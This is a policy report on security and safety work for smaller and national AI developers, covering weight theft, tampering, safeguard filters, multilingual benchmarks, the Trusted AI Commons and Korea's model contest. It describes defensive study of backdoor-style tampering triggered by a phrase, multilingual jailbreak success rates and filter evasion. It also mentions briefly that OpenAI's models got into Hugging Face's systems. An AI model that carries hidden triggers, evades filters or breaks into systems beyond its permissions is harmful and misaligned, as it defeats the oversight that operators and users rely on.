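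In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, argued in early 2025 that security is a burden mostly because it slows down research and product releases, so salaries and equipment may not be the main obstacle. Brundage had large labs in mind, and small teams may find some security rules easier to follow. For example, several of RAND's experts wanted to reduce access to the weights to a few dozen people at most. That would be a painful change for a company with thousands of employees, but a university project may already have fewer people with access.

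### How far the large labs have got

The large labs' own policies suggest that they are far from SL5. The April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets a standard of Security Level 2+ for misuse risks. According to the commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, this means SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers, so it targets roughly the attackers that SL3 covers. The framework's September 2025 version reserved the highest protection, Security Level 4, for models that could fully automate the work of Google's own AI research teams, according to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*.

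Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to pause development if it could not put the required protections in place. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company now considers some commitments sensible only if competitors match them. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic recommends SL4 for the whole industry but promises only to keep applying its existing ASL-3 protections. ASL-3, as Anthropic defined it in 2025, was meant to stop most attackers but not state programmes that specifically target the company.

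Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets a target of July 2027 for broadly hardening its internal systems. The roadmap also describes more experimental research, on the grounds that the world's best-resourced attackers may one day target the company. OpenAI is harder to place on RAND's scale because its 2025 framework does not specify which attackers its "High" security standard should stop.

These are companies' descriptions of their own plans, and outsiders can check little of what the companies have done. A smaller developer has less reason to aim for the higher levels, because an attacker with $10 million to spend would gain little by stealing a model that performs worse than ones anybody can download. The higher levels are more worthwhile if a national model was trained on secret government documents, or if it answers questions from officials whom a foreign state would like to spy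 on.

### What changes when the weights are public

RAND sees no value in securing copies of a model that has already been published. An open-weight developer can therefore skip some of the most expensive measures, such as hardware that limits how fast weights can leave a data centre. But RAND's 38 attack methods all concern theft, and deliberately exclude attacks such as poisoning the training data. The security levels are therefore an incomplete guide for open-weight developers, whose models could still be corrupted.

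Theft still matters until a model is released. RAND knows of at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites Meta's first Llama model in 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. Mistral's chief executive said an employee of a customer with early access leaked the company's model. A smaller developer that gives outside testers or partners an early copy takes the same risk.

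If a model's weights leak before release, the developer can no longer use its own test results to decide whether to release the model. The Swiss team had a rule that a severe and likely risk could stop the release of Apertus 1.5, but the rule would have been useless if the weights had already been circulating. The leaked copy might also have lacked most of the finished model's refusals, since the smaller Apertus model learned most of its own only in the later stages of post-training.

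Smaller models are also quicker to steal. If a model has N weights, each stored in b bytes, and the connection carries r bits per second, copying it takes

t = 8 · b · N / r

seconds. At two bytes per weight, the 70-billion-weight Apertus model takes up 140 gigabytes. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, someone could copy it in about 19 minutes, while a model with a trillion weights would take about four and a half hours. If the developer limited outgoing traffic to one megabit per second, the times would rise to about 13 days and six months. RAND and Brundage both regard the size of leading models as a help to defenders, but a smaller developer benefits from it much less.

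### Tampering and user data

The main danger to a released model is tampering. An attacker could plant documents in the training data, change the training code, or replace the finished weights on the download page with an altered version. A well-made alteration might have no noticeable effect until a user typed a particular phrase, so ordinary tests could easily miss it.

Replacing the weights is the easiest of these attacks to detect. The developer can run the file through a hash function, a program that turns any file into a short string of characters, and publish the string. Changing even one weight produces a different string, so users can run the same function on their own copy and compare the results. The developer should publish the string somewhere other than the download page, since an attacker who controls that page could change both the file and the string. This check costs almost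 nothing, but it only helps people who make the comparison, and it can't detect tampering that happened before the developer computed the string.

The accounts that developers use to publish their models deserve particular protection. An attacker who took over Swiss AI's account, for example, could deliver a corrupted version of Apertus to every public office that downloaded the next update. The download platforms need protection too. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got into the systems of one of them, Hugging Face.

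Publishing a model's weights can reduce how much user data its developer must protect, because users such as the canton of Ticino can run the model on their own machines. But many open-weight developers also run a chatbot, so they hold users' conversations just as a large lab does.

In January 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to the internet without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys for other systems. DeepSeek closed the database soon after Wiz reported it. The company had just drawn worldwide praise for its engineering, so it presumably had people with the skills to secure the database. Basic access control, which is part of SL1, would have prevented the exposure, but even the most sophisticated protection for the model weights would not have.

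### Training on a shared supercomputer

Universities and national projects often train models on computers they do not control. A research supercomputer may have thousands of users from many institutions, who log in from their own laptops and run code they have written or downloaded. The operator cannot examine all that code. An attacker with one researcher's stolen login looks like a legitimate user, and may be able to use a flaw in the system to reach other people's files.

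In May 2020, supercomputing centres in several European countries closed to outside users after discovering intruders. The attackers had stolen researchers' login credentials and used them to move from one centre to another, so a stolen login at one university could endanger computers in another country. They also ran cryptocurrency-mining software on some machines. The centres affected included the University of Edinburgh's, several in Germany, and CSCS in Switzerland, where the Apertus team now trains its models. The attack came years before Apertus existed and is not evidence of how secure CSCS is today.

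In 2021 the security company ESET described Kobalos, malware it had found on academic supercomputers and other systems. On most of the infected machines, the attackers had altered the login program to record users' credentials. ESET could not determine the attackers' goal. Someone may notice cryptocurrency mining because it slows down a computer, but an intruder who changed a few training files might leave no such sign.

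Authorised users can also do damage. ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, confirmed in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with a research team's model training. The company said its commercial models were unaffected. A university with many students and visitors may not cancel their access promptly when they leave.

The supercomputing centre, rather than the AI team, controls many of the necessary protections, including whether users need a second step to log in and how strictly the system separates their projects. The AI team can still limit who may change its data and code, keep a copy of both elsewhere, and compare hashes of the training files before and during a run. RAND suggests a similar comparison against a trusted baseline at SL3. These measures need little computing power, but somebody has to investigate when the hashes differ, and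 a team near the end of its allotted time on the machine will be tempted to continue the run without investigating.

### Protecting methods as well as weights

A developer may also want to protect what it knows about building models. An employee can give away a valuable training trick in a short conversation, while a large weight file takes time to copy. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), published by RAND in July, extends the five levels to techniques and design know-how and lists 44 methods of attack.

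They mainly recommend dividing up knowledge so that few people or machines hold all of it. At the second level, this means telling only the teams that need to know. The third level adds formal secrecy labels and bans personal devices and removable storage from AI research. The fifth bans remote work on the protected methods, restricts travel and may require living quarters on site, which seems impractical for a university. Brundage doubts that companies can afford to protect most of their methods and would concentrate on protecting the weights.

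A fully open developer avoids most of this dispute because it publishes its methods. For a company that competes with other developers, such as LG or Upstage, the second level seems sensible, and the third may be worth considering for its most valuable techniques. But even the Swiss team has a few secrets that would help an attacker, such as its exact safety test criteria and any weaknesses it has found but not yet fixed. These secrets are short enough to pass on in conversation, so it is reasonable to share them only with people who need them. This precaution might also make large labs more willing to share their records of attacks.

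Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also asked 20 experts which attacks were feasible for which attackers. The experts thought even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems, former employees, gullible staff and tampered open-source software. These attacks succeed mainly because the defender is careless, and most would also let an attacker corrupt a model whose weights and methods are public. Tampered software is a particular concern for small teams, which rely on free packages for nearly everything. The RAND researchers recommend checking such packages, staying on a fixed version so that updates can't arrive unnoticed, and opening unfamiliar code in a separate environment.

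### Hired attackers and free advice

A developer can test its defences by paying professionals to attack them. Gekker and colleagues report that commercial red teams can generally imitate crime syndicates and some state groups, although the service is often expensive. No commercial team can fully imitate the strongest states, but this should matter little to most smaller developers, who probably have not tried the ordinary service yet. The Swiss team could ask the outside specialists who tested Apertus 1.5 to attack its infrastructure too.

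Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming and security assessments to large labs and governments. Two of them co-founded Irregular and own shares in it. A fourth author co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring AI agents. According to the paper's disclosure, several of its recommendations, including new red-teaming specifications and auditing procedures, could increase demand for these companies' products. RAND told its peer reviewers about these interests and asked them to look for bias.

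The recommendation that ranked first for cost-effectiveness, an open hub of security resources, is less open to this objection, because it would be free and Irregular has no obvious way to profit from it. Still, the ranking needs some explanation. Fourteen workshop participants rated how important each proposal was, seven other experts estimated the effort, and two researchers counted existing projects with the same aim. The authors then calculated

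cost-effectiveness = average importance / (average effort × (existing projects + 1))

The table shows the results for five of the 20 proposals with published scores.

| Proposal | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Open hub of security resources | 8.75 | 2.29 |
| Auditing procedures for AI companies | 36.83 | 1.74 |
| Specifications for top-tier red-teaming | 18.00 | 1.27 |
| National strategy to deter theft and sabotage | 46.89 | 0.18 |
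| Computing that keeps data encrypted in use | 42.73 | 0.02 |

The hub ranked first despite having the lowest importance score of all 20, because it would take little effort and the researchers found few similar projects. A single rating can also change an importance score greatly, because the researchers converted ratings of 1 to 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100. One top rating therefore counts as much as ten ratings of 4, so one participant could account for nearly all of the hub's score.

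The experts were thinking mainly about leading AI systems, so a hub would probably be more useful to smaller developers than their scores suggest. A large lab already employs people who know which tools work, while a university engineer may have only an afternoon to find out. Gekker and colleagues propose including short notes on what each tool is good for, the date of the last review, and a "Start here" section for people who are not security experts. Brundage suggests worked examples that show how to secure a common open-weight model on common chips. A team could copy one of these without having to work out which of a hundred tools it needs.

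### Buying security from a cloud provider

Many smaller developers could improve their security fastest by renting computers from a large cloud company. RAND says that organisations get a variety of protections just by using modern platforms and cloud providers. At the lowest security level, it advises them to use existing security products, because building their own is more likely to introduce new weaknesses. A cloud company has guards, specialists on duty at night and staff who install updates, and it spreads the cost over many customers. A ministry that runs everything itself keeps its system inside the country but may make it less secure.

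But the customer still has to configure the cloud service, and a careless engineer can leave a database open to the internet with any provider. Attackers can also get in through the provider itself. RAND's list of attack methods includes attacks through the services an organisation uses and through suppliers with access to its information. A national developer also has to consider the provider's home government. Most of the largest cloud companies are American, and American courts can require them to hand over data they store abroad. Access to a service can also end suddenly, as it did in June 2026 when the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals.

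Some chips can encrypt data while they process it, which should prevent even the cloud company's staff from reading it. This makes renting computing power safer, but Gekker and colleagues warn that the technology was not built to withstand sustained attacks by the most capable adversaries. By default, the chip's manufacturer also controls the keys that prove the hardware is genuine, so a Swiss or Korean developer would still have to trust a foreign company, most likely Nvidia.

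The best choice depends on what the developer needs to protect. It risks little by keeping public training data, and weights it intends to publish anyway, on a foreign cloud, provided that it keeps its own copies and checks their hashes. Buying in email, login systems and round-the-clock monitoring also makes sense for most small teams. But there is a good case for keeping confidential documents and citizens' conversations with a domestic provider or on the institution's own machines, even at a higher price. A national supercomputing centre could host this material for several public bodies if it had enough security staff.

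A developer that rents computing from a foreign provider should practise moving its system elsewhere before it has to. Model weights are easy to move, but login systems, filters and monitoring often depend on one provider's software. If the provider cut off access, an institution might restore its chatbot within a day but then run it for weeks without the filters that made it safe to use.

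## Which shared tools can replace work that large labs do in-house?

Free tools now cover two big parts of safety work: testing a model, and screening users' prompts and the model's answers. Large labs have engineers who build and maintain their own versions. A smaller developer can install the free ones in a few days, although using them well takes much longer. A downloaded filter also keeps working when a cloud provider cuts off access.

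### Testing software and ready-made tests

The UK AI Security Institute built Inspect, a program for testing AI models, and released it publicly in May 2024, according to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*. A tester supplies a list of questions, a procedure for presenting them to the model and a method for marking the answers. The procedure may be a single question, a long conversation or a task that requires the model to use other software. A second AI model often marks the answers. Inspect runs the test and records every exchange so that a person can see what went wrong. The parts are interchangeable, so a Korean team could keep a British test's procedure and marking method and replace only the questions.

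Inspect also comes with more than 200 finished tests, according to UK AISI's *Inspect*. Without them, a team has to run the code published with each paper, which may no longer be maintained. The maintainers of the collection, called Inspect Evals, bring tests up to a common standard and refine them when users report problems. CAISI, METR and UK AISI all use the collection, so a university can run some of the same tests they do and compare results.

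This saves a smaller developer a lot of programming. Someone still has to decide which of the 200 tests matter for a hospital chatbot and check whether the automatic scores are right. The institute has since published a playbook of its working methods. In autumn 2026, UK AISI also introduced Transect, a free tool that helps people follow what an AI agent did in a long test and find the parts that deserve a closer look.

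AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, is closer to a ready-made test. Researchers from Stanford and Columbia and specialists from Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia helped develop it, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024). The test consists of hazardous prompts, and several AI models tuned for the purpose judge the answers. Each system receives an overall grade and one for each kind of hazard. The grades depend partly on how well reference models did, which helps a developer that doesn't know whether a 5% failure rate is good. MLCommons offers the test in English and French and has been working on Chinese and Hindi versions.

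MLCommons' jailbreak benchmark applies known jailbreak techniques to prompts in eleven hazard categories and compares the system's safety under these attacks with its ordinary safety, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* (2026). The difference can be large, as the Swiss team found with Apertus 1.5. The draft version of the benchmark worked only with single messages in English, and MLCommons warned that its automatic graders made too many mistakes for high-stakes decisions. Anyone relying on version 1.0 would need to check which of these limits remain.

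### How a safeguard model screens a conversation

A safeguard model is an AI model, usually a fairly small one, that judges whether a conversation breaks a set of rules. The operator runs it next to the main model. A typical check has five steps:

1. The operator writes the rules in ordinary language. For example, the chatbot may explain how a medicine works but must not tell anyone how much would be fatal.
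2. When a user sends a message, the software passes the rules, the message and the earlier conversation to the safeguard model.
3. The safeguard model returns a verdict, such as a category or a score between 0 and 1.
4. The software compares the score with a threshold the operator has set. It then blocks the message, lets it through, or lets it through and adds it to a queue for a person to read.
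5. If the message gets through, the main model writes an answer, and the safeguard model checks that too before the user sees it.

Checking the model's answer catches some jailbreaks that checking the request misses, because a disguised request can still produce an answer that is plainly about making a poison.

Many older filters learned a fixed set of categories from labelled examples, so adding a rule meant collecting new examples and training again. Mistral's Shieldstral, an open-weight model from 2026, checks text and images against rules written in plain language, according to The Next Web. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025 in versions with about 20 billion and 120 billion weights, also takes its rules as text. With either model, a small team can change its policy after a complaint by editing a paragraph. gpt-oss-safeguard also writes out its reasoning, so a person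 can see why it flagged a message.

OpenAI cautioned that gpt-oss-safeguard can be less accurate than a conventional classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples, and that it may take too much time and computing to check everything on a large platform. In its own products, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to choose which content gets the slower check. A smaller developer could do the same but would need a suitable fast classifier for each of its languages.

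For a modest service, the computing is affordable. Suppose a public chatbot has 10,000 conversations a day, with four questions and four answers each. Checking every question and answer takes 80,000 checks, or just under one a second on average. If each check covers 2,000 tokens of rules and conversation, the filter processes 160 million tokens a day. One data-centre chip running a small safeguard model should handle this. At an assumed rent of $2.50 an hour, the chip would cost about $1,800 a month, and busy periods might require a second one. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard needs only about 16 gigabytes of memory, so an institution could also run it, more slowly, on a good desktop machine.

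Reading what the filter flags can cost more than running it. If a share h of conversations is harmful, and the filter flags a share s of the harmful ones and a share f of the harmless ones, then

share of flags that are correct = s · h / (s · h + f · (1 − h))

If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, and the filter catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, only about 8% of its flags will be correct. With 10,000 conversations a day, it would flag nine harmful ones and about 100 harmless ones. A reviewer who spends three minutes on each flag would need almost five and a half hours a day.

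ROOST, a non-profit backed by Google, OpenAI, Discord and Roblox, gives away software for this part of the job. Its program Coop manages the queue of flagged material for human reviewers. Osprey, which Discord built for its own use, lets staff write rules that look for patterns across many accounts, such as the same jailbreak arriving from 50 addresses within an hour. Big internet platforms have had such systems for years, but a university is unlikely to write its own.

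### Filters and tests in other languages

According to Mistral's own comparison, Shieldstral matches models seven times its size. An office in Seoul or Zurich still needs to know how well the filter works in Korean or Swiss German. In researchers' tests, earlier safeguard models, such as Meta's Llama Guard, have generally been weaker outside English.

Recent studies of models' own refusals have found similar problems. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) tested 18 languages and found that requests models reliably refuse in English can succeed in others. Mixing languages and writing one language in another's alphabet each exposed different weaknesses. The paper didn't test separate filters, but safeguard models also learn mostly from English, so a filter that handles Hindi in its own script may well miss the same words in Latin letters.

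A local developer's model does not necessarily resist attacks better. *IndicJR* (2026) tested models with 45,216 prompts in 12 South Asian languages. When the models had to reply in a fixed data format, attacks on Meta's Llama and on a model from the Indian company Sarvam succeeded more than 92% of the time. When the models could reply freely, attacks succeeded every time on every model. The free-reply test therefore can't help in choosing between the models, but it gives no sign that Sarvam's focus on India has made its model harder to break.

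Safety tests do not exist for most languages. Most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026). Benchmarks translated from English can miss what people say. In Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026), Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave the example of the local phrase for a pregnant woman's waters breaking, which translates literally as "thrown away water". A filter meant to pass medical emergencies to a nurse could easily miss it.

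An operator can measure its filter's performance in its own language with a few hundred examples. If the filter catches 80 of 100 harmful messages, the true rate is probably between 71% and 87%. If it catches 320 of 400, the range narrows to about 76% to 84%. Native speakers have to write these messages, and the operator also needs harmless ones to measure false alarms. Some operators may prefer to translate each message into English and filter the translation. This is cheaper, but the translation will lose slang and probably some threats.

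### The Trusted AI Commons

Choosing among so many free tools takes a lot of work. The Trusted AI Commons, one outcome of the AI Impact Summit that India hosted in February 2026, is an attempt to make it easier. According to its founding framework, countries broadly agree on the principles of responsible AI but lack ways to put them into practice, and they have very unequal access to money, technical support and capable institutions. Varsha Radhakrishnan of the Indian think tank CPPR describes the planned Commons as an open repository of benchmarks, red-teaming frameworks, auditing tools and methods for reducing bias, intended especially for poorer countries.

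The Commons is federated, so many organisations contribute resources and each country, not a central body, chooses what it needs and adapts it to its own rules. India hosts a small secretariat, an informal steering group meets twice a year, and volunteers supply the material. By Radhakrishnan's count, 22 countries and UNICEF had endorsed the Commons by the end of February. The United States had not, although it was among the 92 countries and organisations that endorsed the summit declaration, which calls the Commons "voluntary and non-binding" (India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026)).

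Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras, who helped develop the framework, explained the plan for the Commons in *An expert member of the world's first global scientific body on AI* (The Indian Express). Someone who wants to test a farming system, for example, would find the available tools, datasets and test procedures in one place, under liberal licences. The Commons would not commission new tools at first, because his centre, Google and others were already making them. India's government had not yet chosen an organisation to run it.

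The OECD, Mozilla, ROOST, Mistral, the UK institute and the summit's organisers invited developers to submit open-source tools by 31 March 2026. The OECD promised to list selected tools in its existing catalogue and use them to shape the Commons. The catalogue was active in November, but it is much less clear whether the Commons had opened as a working repository by then.

The catalogue is only a starting point for a small team. The 20 newest entries in mid-November included a bias checker for beginners, a data protection checklist for companies in Qatar and a program for coordinating teams of AI agents. Only six of the 20 test how AI models or assistants behave, and one of those dates from 2024. The OECD checks that submissions are described accurately and reviews entries twice a year, but it does not vet or endorse the tools, so a small team still has to try a tool to find out whether it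 works.

India has experience running large repositories. A government platform held more than 14,000 datasets and 331 AI models by July, according to the Financial Express' *Inside India's Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance*. Safety expertise seems scarcer. In October the government had still not formally set up its AI safety institute, and Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, complained that India had not produced a single AI safety benchmark (Ayush, 2026, *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks*). The OECD's catalogue lists an Indian collection of 10,000 pairs of harmful and safe answers, but it is derived from an Anthropic dataset, which tends to support Vatsa's point.

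### Five projects from the Global South

Research groups from Asia, Africa and Latin America launched the Global South AI Safety Research Network at the same summit. Its founders mostly call it the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI. The founding partners include Digital Futures Lab, Ravindran's centre at IIT Madras and ITS Rio in Brazil. They announced five projects for the following year.

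| Project | Planned work |
|---|---|
| Multilingual AI | Benchmarks in more languages |
| Gender and safety | A classification of gender-related harms that a database of incidents can use |
| Procurement | Turning test results into guidance for governments that buy AI |
| Evaluation methods | Methods that suit local concerns and capacities, with a study of effects on jobs |
| Health | Tests of whether current AI tools serve doctors and other clinicians |

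These projects would supply knowledge that Inspect and AILuminate mostly lack about how people in poorer countries use AI and what goes wrong. For example, Chenai Chair of the Masakhane African Language Hub warned at the launch that a farming assistant with a male voice could provoke violence against women in some households, a risk that a tester in London would be unlikely to think of.

The difficulty is scale. Masakhane works on about 50 of Africa's more than 2,000 documented languages. Microsoft's Natasha Crampton asked how careful, community-led testing could cover thousands of languages and continue after the initial effort ends, and nobody at the launch had a full answer. Ravindran urged several similar networks that were starting at the same time to coordinate, since they could easily end up competing for the same few experts.

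### What free tools leave undone

Every tool needs someone who understands it well enough to notice when it fails. A benchmark's official judge failed in the audit of the UN's Apertus system, for example. Rules and thresholds also need adjusting after launch, and a new version of the main model can undo the adjustments. The open hub of security resources that RAND researchers have proposed would have the same limitation.

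Public benchmarks become less useful over time because web crawls may collect the questions, and a model may then learn the expected answers during training. Its score then rises even though it is no safer. Testers can prevent this by keeping questions secret, as MLCommons does with its jailbreak texts, but a developer that can't see which questions its model failed learns less about what to fix. TrustEval, a free toolkit in the OECD's catalogue, instead generates new test data for every run. The changing data makes it harder to compare two versions of a model, unless the team saves one set of questions and tests both versions on it.

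Upkeep costs money too, and free tools often depend on one sponsor. Inspect's future depends largely on the British government, and Shieldstral's on Mistral. An open licence lets others take over an abandoned tool if they have the staff, but users should read the licence first. OpenUK's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) reports that Sarvam, which has state funding, presented two models at the summit as open source under a licence that barred commercial use without permission. The company planned to re-release them as open-weight models a week later. OpenUK also thinks the Trusted AI Commons needs a clearer commitment to open source.

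An outside filter protects only the service that runs it, and a person who downloads Apertus to write propaganda will not install one. Developers of open-weight models could package a filter with the weights and switch it on by default. This would help a newsroom that neglected to add its own filter, but a malicious user would quickly delete the packaged one.

Attackers can practise on a downloaded filter too, but if the operator gives the filter written rules, attackers can't copy the setup exactly without knowing those rules and the operator's threshold.

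### Who gains from a commons?

*What the India AI Summit Leader's Declaration Means for the Future* (Chandrasekhar and Ávila, 2026) argues that the summit declaration's support for shared digital resources is symbolic at best. At worst, it argues, small countries will put money and effort into open data and software that the AI giants then use for free. The paper is criticising the declaration as a whole, but its argument also applies to safety tools. If volunteers in Nairobi write a good Swahili benchmark, OpenAI and Google can use it to improve their products and become harder for a Kenyan developer to compete with.

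Basu (2026), in *What India's Push for Global Digital Repositories Tells Us*, focuses on India's diplomatic reasons for backing shared repositories. India has promoted similar ones for digital public services and cybersecurity, with fairly modest results so far. Basu thinks they appeal to India because they raise its standing among developing countries without forcing it to take sides between the great powers. He still considers them useful because anyone can take part without conditions, but he warns that countries also need money and technology to copy the good practices listed there.

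These critics are probably right that the Commons commits nobody to much. The charge that it mainly serves large companies is weaker for testing software and filters, because large labs already have their own and gain less from free ones than a ministry that has none. Radhakrishnan, who shares some of the doubts about voluntary schemes, gives the example of Nigeria or Tanzania, where a shared benchmark would let officials check a system for fairness before buying it. The charge is harder to judge for language benchmarks, since a Swahili one would benefit both large companies and the many Swahili speakers who already use those companies' chatbots.

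Chandrasekhar and Ávila point to new licences that require users of community datasets to give something back, such as money for maintenance or access to infrastructure. These contributions could cover some of the upkeep. But the requirement conflicts with the usual definition of open source, which OpenUK defends, because that definition lets anyone use the material for any purpose. Public funding avoids the conflict, and Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency already pays people to maintain open-source software.

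Funding should probably go to maintenance before new listings. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, expect upkeep to be the main problem for the Global AI Impact Commons, a separate collection of AI success stories from the same summit. They suggest that it also record failures. A catalogue of safety tools could record failures too, because a note that a filter missed half of the threats in Tamil, for example, would save the next team weeks.

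### An illustration: ten people and a city chatbot

In this invented example, ten people in a city's IT department are building a chatbot about public services on top of an open-weight model. It will handle 10,000 conversations a day in the national language and one minority language. Seven people build and run the service, and three work on safety.

| Job | Existing tool | What the team adds |
|---|---|---|
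| Routine tests | Inspect, with about ten of its finished tests | 300 questions about the city's services, and a check of the automatic marks by hand |
| Screening | Shieldstral or gpt-oss-safeguard | Rules, thresholds and 400 test messages in the minority language |
| Review of flagged conversations | ROOST's Coop | One person for most of each working day |
| Instructions hidden in documents | Indirect Prompt Injection Lab, which tries five attacks with and without defences | The city's own documents |
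| Flaws in the team's code | Antares, Cisco's open-weight models for finding them | Someone to fix what they find |

A good engineer could probably have a first version running within two months. The model and filter together would be much safer than the model alone. If the model answers 10% of harmful requests, the filter misses 10% of those answers, and the two fail independently, 1% of harmful requests get through. The real share would be higher, because wording that gets past one will often get past the other, especially in the minority language.

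The team would start without any record of attacks on its own service and would have to learn from the first weeks of use. Because it would have only one reviewer, a jailbreak posted online on Friday evening could work all weekend. The team could reduce that risk by having the software switch the chatbot to a short list of prepared answers whenever flags rise sharply.

The team would also have nobody who can retrain the model. If the tests show that the chatbot invents deadlines for benefit claims in the minority language, none of these tools will fix the problem. The team could offer that language only for questions with prepared answers, report the fault to the model's developer and wait, or pay someone who can do post-training.

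## Is it safer for a country to build its own model, adapt another or pool resources?

A city office that cannot retrain its chatbot's model relies on the model's developer to fix it. That developer may be a domestic company, a foreign one or an international consortium, depending on how the country gets its AI.

| Route | Who chooses the pretraining data | Who can repair the model itself | Who could take it away |
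|---|---|---|---|
| Train from scratch | The domestic developer | The domestic developer | No foreign supplier |
| Adapt an open-weight model | The original developer | The adapter, through further training only | Nobody, though later versions may be closed |
| Pool with other countries | The consortium | The consortium | Nobody, if the members publish the weights |
| Buy access | The large lab | The large lab | The company or its government |

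### South Korea's contest

South Korea is training models from scratch through a government contest. The Ministry of Science and ICT launched the contest in June 2025 to produce models with about 95% of the performance of the world's best, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea splits AI push into two tracks*. Five teams started, and the ministry has eliminated some at each stage.

In the second stage, which ended in August 2026, the ministry allotted 40 points out of 100 to benchmarks, 35 to expert assessments and 25 to user assessments, as the table shows. The table combines details from Money Today's *Government, after controversy over 'blind evaluation' of Independent AI Foundation Models* (2026) and the Korean journalist 서's *독파모 글로벌 AI 벤치마크 평가 '이변'...후발 주자 모티프 선두* (2026).

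| Part of the score | Points | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 25 | Nine tests of office work, coding, science, knowledge and long texts |
| National Information Society Agency's benchmark | 15 | Mathematics, knowledge, long texts, safety, reliability, Korean, following instructions |
| Ten outside experts | 35 | Strategy, technology, plans, effect on the AI industry |
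| 49 professional users | 15 | Usefulness in practice |
| 185 members of the public | 10 | Ease of use |

Safety was therefore one of seven areas in a benchmark worth 15 points. If the areas counted equally, safety was worth about two points out of 100. The four teams averaged 13.05 on the benchmark and the best scored 13.4, so their scores barely differed. The start-up Motif Technologies came last overall, 3.2 points behind LG, and left the contest, according to ZDNet Korea's *모티프의 독파모 평가 이의 제기는 타당한가* (2026). That gap was probably larger than the points available for safety.

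Safety may have counted a little elsewhere too. The experts liked how LG manages AI risks, and one of the nine tests in the index penalises invented facts. In the first stage, the country's AI Safety Institute helped to assess safety and reliability, according to Digital Today. But the ministry does not seem to have set a minimum safety score, so a team could apparently do badly on safety and still win.

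The ministry did set a minimum for independence, and in January 2026 it eliminated Naver Cloud for missing it, although Naver had passed on benchmarks. Naver's model used encoders from an existing open model, with their weights unchanged. Encoders turn video and sound into numbers a language model can process. According to the ministry, teams may use open-source technology but must reset the weights and do the training themselves (Inven Global, *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project*, 2026). After the evaluation had ended, Naver replied that it had its own encoders and that the borrowed ones were a small part of the model.

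The rule seems to do more for national control than for safety. The ministry objected to where the encoders came from, and there is no sign that anyone tested them for faults. Training every part of a model does remove any fault hidden in the borrowed weights, and it gives the team a better chance of tracing a problem to its cause. But a new encoder can pick up faults from its own training data, and more people have examined a widely used one.

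### What the contest achieved, and what comes next

Motif's model had the best index score of the four, 47 points, while the others scored 37, 35 and 31. The ministry eliminated only Motif, mainly because its model did poorly on usability. Money Today's *Second round of the extended match* reports that the leading foreign models scored between 61 and 63, and that the government calculated that meeting the 95% target required more than 57.

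The ministry reported that the gap between the best foreign and Korean models had narrowed from 19 points to 16 since the first stage, according to OhmyNews' *독자 AI 모델 '3강' 굳혔다... 업스테이지·SKT·LG AI연구원 다음 단계로*. But the 16-point gap was for Motif's model, which did not advance, and the best team that did advance was 26 points behind.

LG, which had the lowest index score, trained its model further and released it as K-EXAONE 2.5 in November. 이 reports that the company measured an improvement of more than 70% across 24 benchmarks in eight weeks and cut the number of supported languages from ten to two. Supporting only two languages makes safety testing much easier. The eight weeks of extra training, aimed at benchmark scores, are also a good reason to repeat the safety tests, because further training can weaken a model's refusals.

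A domestic developer can know local risks better than a foreign one. LG wrote its own safety test for risks specific to Korea. The first K-EXAONE scored 97.83 on it, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b 92.48 and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B 66.15, according to 박 in *LG, 독자 AI 파운데이션 모델 'K-엑사원' 공개…세계 순위 7위 진입*. A company usually does well on a test it has written, so LG's first place means little. The 26-point difference between the two foreign models is better evidence, since LG had no obvious reason to favour OpenAI over Alibaba. It suggests that a Korean institution's choice of which model to adapt matters a great deal.

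The government is paying about 40 billion won ($30 million) for each remaining team to rent 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips. In August the ministry doubted whether to spread support across several teams and was considering putting everything into one large model. It has since decided to do both. The contest will continue until the ministry picks two finalists in February 2027, and a separate programme for a much larger model, with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of public money, will start in March, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (2026).

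*Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports that 3.9 trillion won of this money is for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion won is for training data. These make up the whole budget, so no public money is visibly set aside for safety staff. Participating companies must match the government's investment and could pay for safety staff themselves if the ministry asks them to. One percent of the public money would be 47 billion won, or about $35 million, nearly half of what the UK institute appears to spend in a year.

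Concentrating on one model would help with safety because the three teams now compete for the same few Korean specialists, and a single developer could employ enough of them to cover the safety work properly. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon told parliament that the contest had been too small in people and data as well as money (이 (2026), in *프런티어 AI 경위 따지자…배경훈 "대통령 지시사항이 아니다"*). But if every ministry uses the same model, a jailbreak that works on one service will probably work on all of them, and there will be no tested domestic alternative to switch to.

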